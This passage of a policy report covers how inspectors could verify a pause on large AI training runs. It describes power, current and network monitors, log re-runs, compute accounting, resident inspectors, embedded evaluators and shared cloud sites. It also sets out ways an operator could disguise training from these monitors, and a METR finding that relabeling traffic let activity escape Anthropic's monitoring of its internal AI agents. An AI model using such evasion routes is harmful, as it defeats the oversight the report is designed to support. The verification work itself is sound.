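| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Informants and intercepted communications | Hard for outsiders to check |

The layers that rely on people need the least preparation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, any of whom might notice a violation. Security features in the chips would give the most exact information, but inspectors might have to wait for new hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The most useful technical tools for a pause at an existing site are those that inspectors can add to installed chips.

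### Power and current

A power meter that takes readings often enough can help show whether the chips in a row are training a model or running inference. In each round of training, which takes about a second, the chips calculate at full power and then draw roughly 30 percent less while they exchange corrections. Since the chips wait for one another, power use rises and falls in step across the whole cluster. Inference doesn't produce this synchronized pattern, because customers' requests start and finish at different times.

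Ansari found that tests against a deceptive operator were missing, and two experiments from October and November 2026 begin to supply them. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a data center where one large job, either training or inference, took up 90 percent of the computing load and several small training jobs made up the rest. Their software searches five minutes of meter readings for a regular pulse and follows it if its frequency drifts, a technique borrowed from sonar.

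The software recognised at least 96 percent of the training runs and raised false alarms in 1 percent of the five-minute periods without a large run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. An ordinary billing meter that reports every 15 minutes would therefore be too slow.

The researchers also tested eight ways an operator might disguise training. Seven hid at most about a quarter of the five-minute periods. The strongest version of the eighth hid 73 percent of them, but the software caught 87 percent of these runs within a day. Training a small language model with this disguise on a real chip also took 93 percent more computing to reach the same result. If the same increase applied to large models, a forbidden run that would normally take 40 days would take 77, giving inspectors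 more time to find it.

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute period means almost three false alarms a day from each meter. With one meter for each row of 20 racks, the 1,000 running racks would need 50 meters, which would produce about 144 false alarms a day. The researchers therefore also combined a full day's readings into a single test, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. If inspectors restarted that test every day on all 50 meters, they would get a false alarm about once every 20 days.

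These rates come from simulated data. Kimpson and colleagues took their model of training power from published measurements, but they designed the inference model themselves and have not compared it with a real facility. Their method detects a regular schedule, so some bulk inference jobs and small training runs that the pause allows could also set it off. It found all the large runs they tested, including those that made up only 20 percent of the computing load. But seventy racks would be only 7 percent of the 1,000 still running, which is another reason to meter each row separately.

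Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) uses measurements from a real chip, an Nvidia H200. He clamped a probe around a cable supplying the chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Earlier researchers had used labelled examples to teach software to tell training from inference. Kimpson reports that two such studies reached 97 and 98 percent accuracy, but that detection fell below 50 percent against some methods of disguising the work. He instead fitted a statistical model only to the permitted activities, which were generating text, reading prompts and idling. The monitor flags anything that looks different, so it needs no examples of forbidden work.

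The monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid training bursts of five seconds to four minutes among declared inference. The monitor caught all 188 bursts that he scored, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

At one false alarm per 8.8 hours for each chip, the 72,000 running chips would produce more than 8,000 false alarms an hour. Probing only one chip per rack would still produce over 100. The real rate could be higher, because the tested chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and generated text for less than half an hour. Inspectors could use these probes for spot checks on a few racks, but they could not investigate every alarm from a full set.

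The monitor also depends on good recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left out an activity, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly while that activity ran, so inspectors would notice the mistake. They would find it much harder to notice a second error, in which he fitted the model without recordings of an idle chip but included them when setting the alarm threshold. This raised the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 bursts and gave no false alarms. Recordings that include training could also cause the monitor to miss it. Inspectors should therefore supervise the recordings and later test the monitor by having the operator run some known training. They should also record on several days, because a monitor using a reference from a few minutes of one day flagged 29 percent of the text generation on other days.

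An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. Ordinary non-AI computing kept the alarm on almost continuously. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and did not adapt the disguises to his detector. An operator that serves many models would have to declare and record every kind of work it runs, and Kimpson did not test how quickly that task grows. Fitting the probes could also be difficult, since Baker and colleagues say that precise readings from individual chips may require changes to the server itself.

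Row meters are therefore more practical for a pause in the near future. They are cheap and need no access to the chips, but someone still has to test the October method at a working data center.

### Traffic between the racks

Network traffic is a second sign of training, because the racks have to exchange corrections after every round. A counter on a network link records how much data passes and when. If many racks exchange equal bursts of data at the same moments, they may be training one model together.

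A network tap copies some of the data crossing a link. Baker and colleagues consider taps on the links inside a rack very difficult to build, because those links carry around a terabyte a second and use proprietary technology. Links between servers or racks carry closer to 100 gigabytes a second and are easier to reach, but a tap there misses everything that stays inside the server or rack. Even at the lower speed, the tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds, so it could keep only a random sample.

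Inspectors would then have to work out from the samples whether the chips ran only the declared program. Baker and colleagues describe this as an unsolved problem. If the operator encrypts the traffic, it would also have to give inspectors the keys. Because a tap handles model weights and customers' data, the operator would need proof that the device could not leak them. Traffic counters could be ready much sooner than taps that can verify a whole workload.

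### Limiting the connections

Inspectors can also make large training runs impractical by restricting the traffic. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and the operator stores each correction in two bytes. Every copy then has to send and receive about 2 terabytes per round. A rack of 72 chips, each with a 400-gigabit connection, can do this in about half a second.

| Connection to each rack | Time to exchange 2 terabytes | Time for 10,000 rounds |
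|---|---|---|
| 28,800 gigabits per second | 0.6 seconds | 1.5 hours |
| 25 gigabits per second | 11 minutes | 74 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 5 years |

The times cover only the exchange of data, not the calculations. Sending text to customers needs far less capacity. A rack that produced a million words a second would send about 50 megabits per second, so a 1-gigabit connection would also have plenty of room for customers' prompts. The operator would notice the limit mainly when installing a new model, which would take 4.4 hours instead of seconds. Images and video would need a faster connection.

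The operator could unplug the fast fibre between the running racks, as it does for the idle ones, and leave each rack a slow connection to the outside. Inspectors would seal the unused ports. A physically slow connection is easier to trust than a software speed limit that an engineer can change. If a model needs several racks to serve customers, those racks can keep their fast links to each other, and the limit would apply to the group as a whole.

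A limit on connections does not stop training inside a rack or group. A single rack needs 160 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, while a group of 20 would need eight. Racks could also still generate attempts for RL, since those are mostly text, although the limit would slow the delivery of updated weights to those racks. Training methods that need less communication would weaken the limit further, and Baker and colleagues point to the growing success of training spread over many smaller clusters. The equipment is ordinary, but the inspectorate would have to review the limit as those methods improved.

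### Re-running samples from the logs

A workload log records which model ran on which chips, when it ran, and its inputs and outputs. Inspectors can use the log to explain suspicious readings, but the operator writes it, so they need to check it. To do this, they choose entries at random, rerun them on a trusted machine, and compare the outputs with the log. Baker and colleagues suggest using a small cluster that the inspectorate supplies and secures, while the operator controls what information leaves it.

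If a fraction f of the entries is false and inspectors re-run n of them, the chance of picking at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of the log entries are false, checking 300 entries at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. The number of checks needed depends on the share of false entries, not the length of the log, so a small trusted cluster can check a very large site. As with the sampled racks, inspectors have to recognise a false entry when they check it. Chips can give slightly different answers when they repeat the same calculation, which might make an accurate entry look false. Baker and colleagues think operators could control this variation in inference at low cost.

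If the pause allows small training runs, inspectors can check those too. The operator saves copies of the model as it trains, and inspectors rerun a randomly chosen stretch of training between two copies. A dishonest operator might prepare records that pass this test, so researchers have proposed further checks, such as requiring the training data to be in a random order that inspectors can verify. That check does not work for RL in which the model generates its own data during training. Researchers have done only limited experiments on how well the other checks resist a determined cheater.

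Inspectors could begin re-running ordinary inference fairly soon, once they have a secure machine and the operator's cooperation. But they can only re-run what is in the log. To check whether the operator left anything out, they have to compare the log with the total time the chips were available.

### Adding up the chip time

Baker and colleagues call this comparison compute accounting. For a pause, the sum is

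unaccounted compute = total possible chip time − verified shutdown − verified permitted work

The example site's 100,800 chips can provide 2,419,200 chip-hours a day. The table shows how inspectors might account for those hours, using invented figures for the running racks.

| Item | Chip-hours per day |
|---|---|
| Total possible | 2,419,200 |
| Sealed racks with no power | −691,200 |
| Running racks waiting for customers, according to power meters | −345,600 |
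| Inference in the log, confirmed by re-running samples | −1,296,000 |
| Unaccounted | 86,400 |

The remaining 86,400 chip-hours equal 3,600 chips working all day, or 5 percent of the chips in the running racks. This gap may not be a violation, because inspectors can measure how long a rack was on but have to estimate how much of that time the logged work needed. The estimate depends on the chips' utilisation, the share of their peak speed that they achieve, which Baker and colleagues say can vary from below 1 percent to around 90 percent.

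Inspectors can estimate how long the logged work should have taken by dividing the number of operations in it by the number a chip could do in an hour with efficient software. Suppose a batch of answers would take one hour on a chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed. If the operator's software reached only 20 percent, the batch would take two hours, and an honest operator would have an hour it could not explain. But if inspectors accept the 20 percent figure without checking it, a dishonest operator could run the batch at 40 percent and use the extra hour for something else.

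Inspectors could also estimate the number of operations from the power readings, but the energy a chip needs per operation varies with the type of work. A third option is to compare each chip's power pattern with the pattern expected from the declared work, as in Kimpson's November experiment. Kimpson also cites earlier work with Baker and Graham, which found that inspectors can use power readings to set a much tighter limit on how much computing could be hidden when they can re-run the declared work.

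The next table shows what errors of different sizes would mean for the 72,000 chips in the running racks, at the training rate used in earlier sections.

| Share of running chip time unaccounted | Equivalent chips | Days to reach 10^24 FLOP | Days to reach 10^25 FLOP | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 720 | 16 | 160 | 1,600 |
| 5% | 3,600 | 3 | 32 | 320 |
| 20% | 14,400 | Less than 1 | 8 | 80 |

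Baker and colleagues think methods that observe chips from outside suit rules under which a fairly small amount of undeclared computing does not matter. An error of 5 percent might be acceptable for a six-month ban on runs above 10^26 FLOP, if other sites added little computing, but it would be far too large for a ban that started at 10^24 FLOP. Limits on connections between racks would also help, because an operator could not easily combine spare hours on hundreds of racks to train one model.

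### Prototypes and the option of switching off

The prototypes are still much smaller than a data center. Amodo, the hardware company that hosted the chip in Kimpson's November experiment, is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also lists work on power analysis, tap design and ways to prove that an operator has wiped a chip's memory. Amodo wants to make it possible to prove, among other things, that a group of chips does only inference, which inspectors would need to know during a partial pause.

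The same article describes a testbed run by Lucid Computing, a startup that has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the instruments, controls the test plan, and publishes the results, including failures. This makes the testbed a better guide to readiness than a developer's demonstration of its own instrument. Amodo gives no detection or false-alarm rates for either project. It also says it needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most, so a government planning for a pause could influence the work now by specifying a claim.

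Article VII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues calls for continuous checks on how chips are used, through inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and re-runs of declared work. The treaty's technical body could also restrict the connections between chips. If it still could not be confident that the chips were doing only permitted work, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off.

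A domestic inspectorate could apply that rule rack by rack. If the pause bans runs above 10^25 FLOP and lasts 100 days, the inspectorate can tolerate about 1,160 unaccounted chips, assuming every other site is fully accounted for. If its methods leave 5 percent of running chip time unexplained, the operator can keep about 320 racks running and has to switch off the other 680. If they leave only 1 percent unexplained, all 1,000 can stay on. At the assumed rent of $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, those 680 racks are worth about $5.9 million a day, so the operator would have a strong reason to help inspectors improve their measurements.

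## What resident inspectors do on site

Seals, meters and logs only help if someone notices discrepancies between them and investigates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept resident inspectors at American reactors for that purpose since the late 1970s. Their record suggests that they are good at following up changes but can overlook a fault that everyone on site has got used to.

### Residents at reactors and slaughterhouses

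Two resident inspectors work at each operating nuclear plant. A resident usually starts the day in the control room, reading the operators' logs and checking which equipment is out of service. The resident then attends the plant's morning meeting, reads the problems staff have reported since the day before, and briefs the NRC's regional office. The resident spends the rest of the day walking through the plant, watching maintenance and tests, and checking whether the plant has fixed earlier problems. Residents have roughly the same access as plant employees. They make some visits at night and on weekends.

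Two people on 40-hour weeks can cover at most 80 of the 168 hours in a week, so residents see only a sample of the plant's work. Specialist teams from the regional offices add to their inspections. In March 2026 the NRC voted to scale back its inspection programme. Together with savings from 2025 and proposed cuts to security inspections, this reduces the hours of baseline inspection, the minimum that every plant receives, by 38 percent. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, each plant keeps its two residents, but some regional inspections will become smaller and less frequent. Inspectors will work remotely when documents and interviews are sufficient.

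The NRC justifies the cuts with 25 years of results, which showed that some inspections took a lot of effort and found very little. An AI inspectorate would start with no such record, so it could not yet know which checks were safe to drop.

American meat inspection has a stricter rule about presence than nuclear inspection, which lets a reactor keep running after its resident inspectors go home. A meat plant may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is there throughout (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*).

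A data center that serves customers day and night could not sensibly shut down whenever an inspector fell ill. But the meat rule would suit jobs that are infrequent and easy to schedule, such as opening a sealed row, installing new chips, packing trays for repair or reconnecting network cables. The access law could forbid the operator to do these jobs without an inspector present.

### What residents missed at Davis-Besse

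In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle, probably for years, and the acid had eaten through more than 15 centimeters of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimeter thick still held back the reactor's pressure there.

Resident inspectors had worked at the plant throughout. The NRC knew of several symptoms, including rust that kept clogging air monitor filters and boric acid that built up on cooling equipment. Plant staff blamed leaking flanges, a familiar and less serious fault, and inspectors did not investigate far enough to find the real cause. They could not inspect the lid on their daily walks because it is out of reach while the reactor runs.

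Officials above the residents made mistakes too. In late 2001, NRC staff wanted plants with suspected cracks to check for them by the end of the year, but they let Davis-Besse run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that they did so largely to limit the cost to the company.

Something similar could happen at the example site if the meter on a sealed row read 130 kilowatts every night, which is what one rack draws. The operator might blame a faulty sensor, and after a month the residents might stop asking about it. The inspectorate should therefore keep every unexplained reading open until someone outside the resident team accepts the explanation.

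### Capture and how to limit it

Inspectors who spend a long time at one site can come to share the operator's view of what matters, a problem known as capture. This can happen without bribery, because residents depend on the operator's staff for explanations, see them every day and may hope to work for the company later.

The NRC's main defence has been to move its inspectors, limiting them from 1997 to seven years at a plant. In 2024 it issued guidance that allowed exceptions, but the strict limit remained in another manual. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* found that such inconsistency can undermine confidence in the regulator and contribute to the appearance of a conflict of interest. The report did not substantiate the allegation examined in the same case, so the finding is not evidence that a long stay had corrupted anyone's judgement.

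The NRC then removed the strict limit, and in September 2025 it extended the general maximum to ten years, still with exceptions. Its staff argued that other safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity. Visits by regional teams are an obvious such safeguard, but six months later the NRC voted to reduce them.

A pause of a few months would end long before either limit applied. In that time, capture is more likely to come from inexperience, because new inspectors learn what is normal from the operator's engineers. Rotating them quickly could make this worse, since each newcomer has to learn the site from scratch. Charnock and colleagues suggest that staff not based at the company should periodically review the findings. At a data center, an outside team could come every two weeks and repeat a random selection of the residents' checks without seeing the earlier results. The inspectorate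 could also test its own people, for example by swapping in a seal with the wrong number and timing how long a resident takes to report it.

Charnock and colleagues also recommend that evaluators disclose financial ties and wait before joining the developer or a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Waiting periods reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but make inspectors harder to recruit.

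Residents also need a reporting line that bypasses the operator and any officials whose job is to promote the AI industry. Even within an inspectorate, a manager may want to soften a finding. The NRC Office of the Inspector General investigated a complaint that a supervisor had suppressed apparent violations at nuclear plants. It did not substantiate the complaint, and it found cases in which the supervisor had eventually agreed with an inspector. But the NRC had issued one of the disputed items only as an "observation", and the plant still had not resolved it when the investigation ended. Data center residents should be able to record a disagreement where their supervisor cannot delete it.

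### A working day at the example site

The schedule below is a planning example for one resident on an eight-hour day shift. A colleague would repeat the gate and sensor checks at night.

| Task | Hours | What the inspector compares |
|---|---|---|
| Gate log | 1 | Crates and serial numbers with declared deliveries and repairs |
| Sensor review | 1 | Meter readings and camera footage with the night's work records |
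| Seal round | 1 | 20 of the 60 seals with the numbers in the register |
| Job-queue sample | 1.5 | 300 log entries with re-runs on a trusted machine |
| Unannounced walk | 2 | Four racks and their cables with the baseline inventory |
| Staff questions | 0.5 | Employees' accounts with each other and with the records |
| Report | 1 | The day's findings with open questions from earlier days |

Suppose the gate log shows that three trays holding 12 chips left for repair overnight. The inspector confirms that the register now lists the chips as in transit, that the night inspector watched a technician pack the crates, and that the crates left with the inspectorate's seals on them.

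The sensor review covers 20 power meters on idle rows, 50 on running rows and about 40 cameras. Nobody could watch all the footage, so software flags movement in it, along with unusual meter readings. The inspector also follows up on gaps in the records. If a camera stopped for 11 minutes at 3 a.m., for example, the inspector checks the power readings for those minutes and adds that row's seals to the morning round.

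To reopen an idle row, someone would have to break its three seals. If the inspector examines 20 of the 60 seals at random, the chance of including at least one of those three is

1 − (40 × 39 × 38) / (60 × 59 × 58) = 71 percent

A second daily round raises the chance of finding a broken seal to 92 percent, and a third raises it to 98 percent. A row of 20 racks needs eight days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the inspector would very probably find the break before then. Software on the inspector's own device should choose which seals to check each morning, because an operator who knew the order would also know how long it had to replace a broken one.

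The job queue is the operator's list of running and waiting work. The trusted machine can rerun the 300 sampled entries with little help, but it cannot show whether the output went back into training. The inspector therefore traces three or four entries by hand, asking which customer sent the request, where the answer went and who put that model on those racks.

The unannounced walk starts at a random time and follows a random route. It is meant to catch recent changes, such as a new cable between two rows or a locked door where the drawings show an open corridor. The inspector and a colleague also open four racks, spending half an hour on each. At that rate, the 270 racks in the earlier baseline sample would take more than two months, so the walk can't replace that first inspection.

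When something needs explaining, the inspector asks two technicians separately and compares their answers. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels evaluators cannot see. But employees may also mention a concern in casual conversation that they have never raised with a manager. This is a good reason to keep the same inspectors on site for weeks at a time, even though familiarity increases the risk of capture.

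The report goes to the inspectorate the same day, before the operator can comment on it. It should list what the inspector checked, what did not match and what they could not check. The NRC's inspector general found that reports from the agency's four regions gave inconsistent detail about the documents supporting their findings, because the standard was unclear and inspectors had received little training on it. A fixed form would help reviewers notice, for example, that nobody had opened a rack in row 31 for six weeks.

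### Whole-Lab Inspection

The Whole-Lab Inspection proposal in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) would give inspectors much wider access to the company and rely far less on special instruments. American and Chinese inspectors would each work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could enter offices and data centers, question staff, and read but not change company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use.

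Companies already have much of this material. They keep logs of experiments, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes, according to AI Frontiers. Inspectors could use AI systems to search these records for violations, starting with the jobs that use the most computing power. According to the proposal, verifying a slowdown requires no new technology. The proposal is for an international agreement, but it suggests that a government could quickly introduce the same inspections at home after a political shock.

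That claim is most convincing for tools designed to protect secrets. Some of the unfinished technology would let inspectors confirm that chips did permitted work without seeing the work. Inspectors who are allowed to read everything can manage without that technology, if the company or its government accepts the loss of secrecy. They can also learn things that meters can't measure, such as why a team generated a million answers the night before. A developer would struggle to hide a large run from them, because it would have to keep any mention of the run out of every message and meeting.

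But most of the records come from the company under inspection. In March 2026, an employee of METR spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The system monitored only traffic labeled as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and changing a single setting relabeled the traffic so that it escaped monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Someone working inside the company found a gap that outsiders would probably have missed, which supports Whole-Lab Inspection. But the gap also shows that a company's records can be incomplete even when the company isn't trying to deceive anyone.

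A dishonest developer could record a training run on 70 racks as 70 separate inference jobs. None of them would stand out in a list sorted by size, so inspectors would need power meters or traffic counters to detect the run. AI Frontiers points out that inspectors can't count training runs by hand the way American and Russian inspectors once counted nuclear warheads.

The volume of records is another difficulty. When METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Inspectors could use such agents to find leads, but an agent's failure to find a violation would be weak evidence of compliance.

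Resident inspectors can replace tools meant mainly to protect secrets, but they cannot replace an independent measurement of what the hardware is doing. For a domestic pause, read-only access to company records would work well alongside a power meter on every row of servers, because the records show what the work is for and the meters can expose work that the records omit.

### Embedded evaluators and OpenAI's disputed pledge

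Embedded evaluators also work inside AI companies, but they study models and safety practices. They might test whether a model deceives its users, or whether the company would notice an AI agent breaking its rules. Charnock and colleagues focus on the risks of companies' internal use of AI, but they say embedded assessments could eventually cover compliance with a commitment to slow development.

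In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting an outside team and giving it desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access."

Anthropic gave six METR employees employee-level access in October. METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR may also say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, for example, conducts narrower reviews for Anthropic and needs the company's approval to publish.

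Anthropic compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. This objection is stronger against Whole-Lab Inspection, in which inspectors would monitor nearly everything a company does.

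Some evaluators also have commercial ties to the AI companies. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator and pays for its work directly. The two companies already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

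ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what four organisations will do under agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will study OpenAI's largest RL run and its monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

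Apollo's terms at OpenAI are much narrower than METR's at Anthropic. They appear in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and in Apollo's own statement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Agreed claims, models and periods |
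| Talking to staff | Employees may share information as with a colleague, except in set categories | Staff approved by OpenAI; for substantive talks with others, Apollo must involve OpenAI |
| Publishing | No company veto; redactions in narrow categories | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the published evidence |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety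 program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports all three positions. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge.

Judging by the published terms, the critics are right about the current arrangement. An ordinary employee can have a substantive conversation with a colleague without first involving management. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it could still keep the promise by widening access later, but it has not said when it will.

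Of the four projects, METR's study of the largest RL run is closest to an inspector's work. METR will be able to query saved copies of the model from that run, so if OpenAI announced a pause, METR might notice copies made after the stated stopping time. It would not learn about a run under another name or at an undisclosed site. If an employee told Apollo about such a run, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. A resident inspector would need the right to report the employee's remark to the inspectorate immediately and check the racks the same day.

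## Inspecting a developer's clusters in shared cloud and colocation buildings

At the example site, inspectors deal with one developer that uses the whole building. Most leading developers also rent computing power, sometimes in halls that house other companies' machines. The inspectorate must then work out which chips the developer is using, and much of the evidence belongs to a cloud company or landlord that the pause may not bind.

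### Five ways to house a cluster

SpaceXAI, formed when xAI merged with SpaceX, runs its own site, Colossus 2. In May 2026, Elon Musk said the company was training its next Grok model there, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*.

Colossus 1, SpaceX's older site in Memphis, is a whole building leased to another developer. The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* reports that Anthropic took over its full capacity of more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX could spare the site partly because its mix of chip types was poorly suited to training Grok, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*.

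A developer can also rent a dedicated cluster on a cloud company's campus. Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion to Amazon until April 2036 and at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft until May 2033, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The reported terms do not identify specific racks, but a cloud company would normally set clusters aside for a customer of this size. Anthropic also buys short-term computing at a higher price when demand exceeds its long-term capacity. A cloud company can supply this from any free machines in a shared pool.

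In a colocation building, a landlord supplies space, power and cooling to many tenants, who keep their machines in locked cages. The closest current example is Anthropic's agreement with Lambda, a cloud company, for about $41.3 billion of computing. Either side can cancel most of the agreement if Lambda does not lease a building in time. Lambda would be the landlord's tenant and Anthropic would be Lambda's customer, but the reported terms do not show whether Lambda would share the building with other tenants.

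The table shows who would typically hold the evidence. Individual contracts differ.

| Arrangement | Keys | Power readings | Network records | Job logs | Consent needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own building | Developer | Developer; utility for the whole site | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Whole building leased | Landlord, often also the developer | Landlord; utility for the whole site | Whoever runs the switches | Developer | Landlord and developer |
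| Dedicated cloud cluster | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company | Developer; cloud company has the hours billed | Cloud company and developer |
| Shared pool | Cloud company | Cloud company, by machine | Cloud company | Developer; cloud company knows which machines it assigned | Cloud company and developer |
| Cage in a colocation building | Landlord and tenant | Landlord, by circuit | Tenant inside the cage; landlord for cables between cages | Tenant or its customer | Landlord, tenant and developer |

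If inspectors rely on a court order instead of consent, the order should name every company in the last column. The chips may belong to yet another company. For instance, Anthropic leases Google's TPUs from the chip company Broadcom, so Broadcom might have to agree before inspectors could have a failed chip shredded.

Inspectors should not treat the host as a neutral witness. xAI rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google, according to *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026). A rival host like xAI has little reason to help a paused developer cheat, but it might exaggerate a suspicion. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have mixed interests because they compete with Anthropic, buy its products and have invested in it, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

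A list of addresses would also miss a lot of rented capacity. By October 2026, Anthropic had contracted 15 gigawatts of computing, much of it for later years. Better Data Center Project could link only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts to specific sites in *How AI is powered* (2026). The inspectorate's right of access should therefore cover any building that a supplier uses to fulfil its contracts with the developer.

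### Drawing a boundary around 20,000 chips

Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips in a cloud company's hall, which has 600 racks in 30 rows of 20. Those chips could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about six days. The chips fill 277 racks and 14 of the 18 trays in another. If the racks are adjacent, they take up 13 full rows, plus 17 full racks and the partly filled one in a fourteenth row.

The simplest boundary encloses all 14 rows. The cloud company moves its other customers off the remaining 160 chips, and inspectors count all 20,160 as the developer's. At the assumed rent of $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, leaving those chips unused would cost about $19,000 a day. This small cost avoids the need to divide a rack whose chips share a power supply and their fastest links.

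If the developer's racks are scattered across the hall, each row meter combines several customers' power. The cloud company should group the developer's work into the same rows before monitoring starts. It can do this without moving hardware, by assigning the developer to different machines, but copying the data might interrupt service. If the work stays scattered, inspectors would need a meter on each of 278 racks instead of on each of 14 rows.

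At full load, the 14 rows draw 36 of the hall's 78 megawatts. Inspectors can check that they have not missed a supply by comparing

power entering the hall = developer's rows + all other rows + losses

The cloud company can report the power use of the other 16 rows as one total, so inspectors don't learn how busy any single customer is. If the readings are accurate to half a percent, the figure for the hall's supply could be off by about 390 kilowatts, the load of three racks. Inspectors would therefore also have to look for power cables that cross the boundary.

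The network is harder to divide because cloud companies often use software to separate customers on the same switches. An engineer could connect the developer's rows to another customer's just by changing a setting. Throughout the pause, the developer's rows should have their own switches, with a traffic counter on every fibre that leaves them, including those to storage and other halls.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic on the link between a data center's clusters and outside networks. In a shared building, that link may carry every customer's data, while traffic between two halls might never cross it. The recorder would have to be installed on the developer's own link, before the developer's traffic joins other customers' traffic.

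Inspectors could avoid handling any data by limiting connections, as they might at the example site. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, this requires physical access but no view of the code, so a cloud company should find it easier to accept.

In a colocation building, the cage already marks a boundary around the developer's machines, but cables run out of it. Tenants connect to each other and to internet carriers in a "meet-me room", and EdgeConneX, a data center company, allows visitors into these rooms only with an escort. Inspectors should trace the developer's cables there and check the landlord's orders for new connections, because one order could link the cage to another tenant's machines.

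### Chips that change tenants during the pause

A developer that stops training will want to stop paying for idle chips, and the cloud company may have other customers waiting. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic uses at least 66 percent of its computing for training, research and internal work. Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft minimum payments even if it uses nothing, but its agreement with SpaceX is more flexible. According to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, that agreement covers two data center clusters, and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. Another customer could therefore take over a whole site during a long pause.

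Suppose the developer in the shared hall gives up five of its 14 rows, and the cloud company rents the 7,200 chips in those rows to someone else. The rows should stay off until inspectors have checked the new boundary. If the chips ran unrecorded for two days, they could perform more than 10^24 FLOP.

Inspectors first copy the job logs, because the cloud company will wipe the storage for the next customer, which could destroy evidence of earlier work. They then take final meter readings, check serial numbers and watch technicians unplug the fibre between the five rows and the other nine. The register then lists 12,960 chips for the developer and 7,200 for the new customer. If any of the 7,200 return to the developer, inspectors have to verify them again, because they lost continuity of knowledge while someone else was using the chips.

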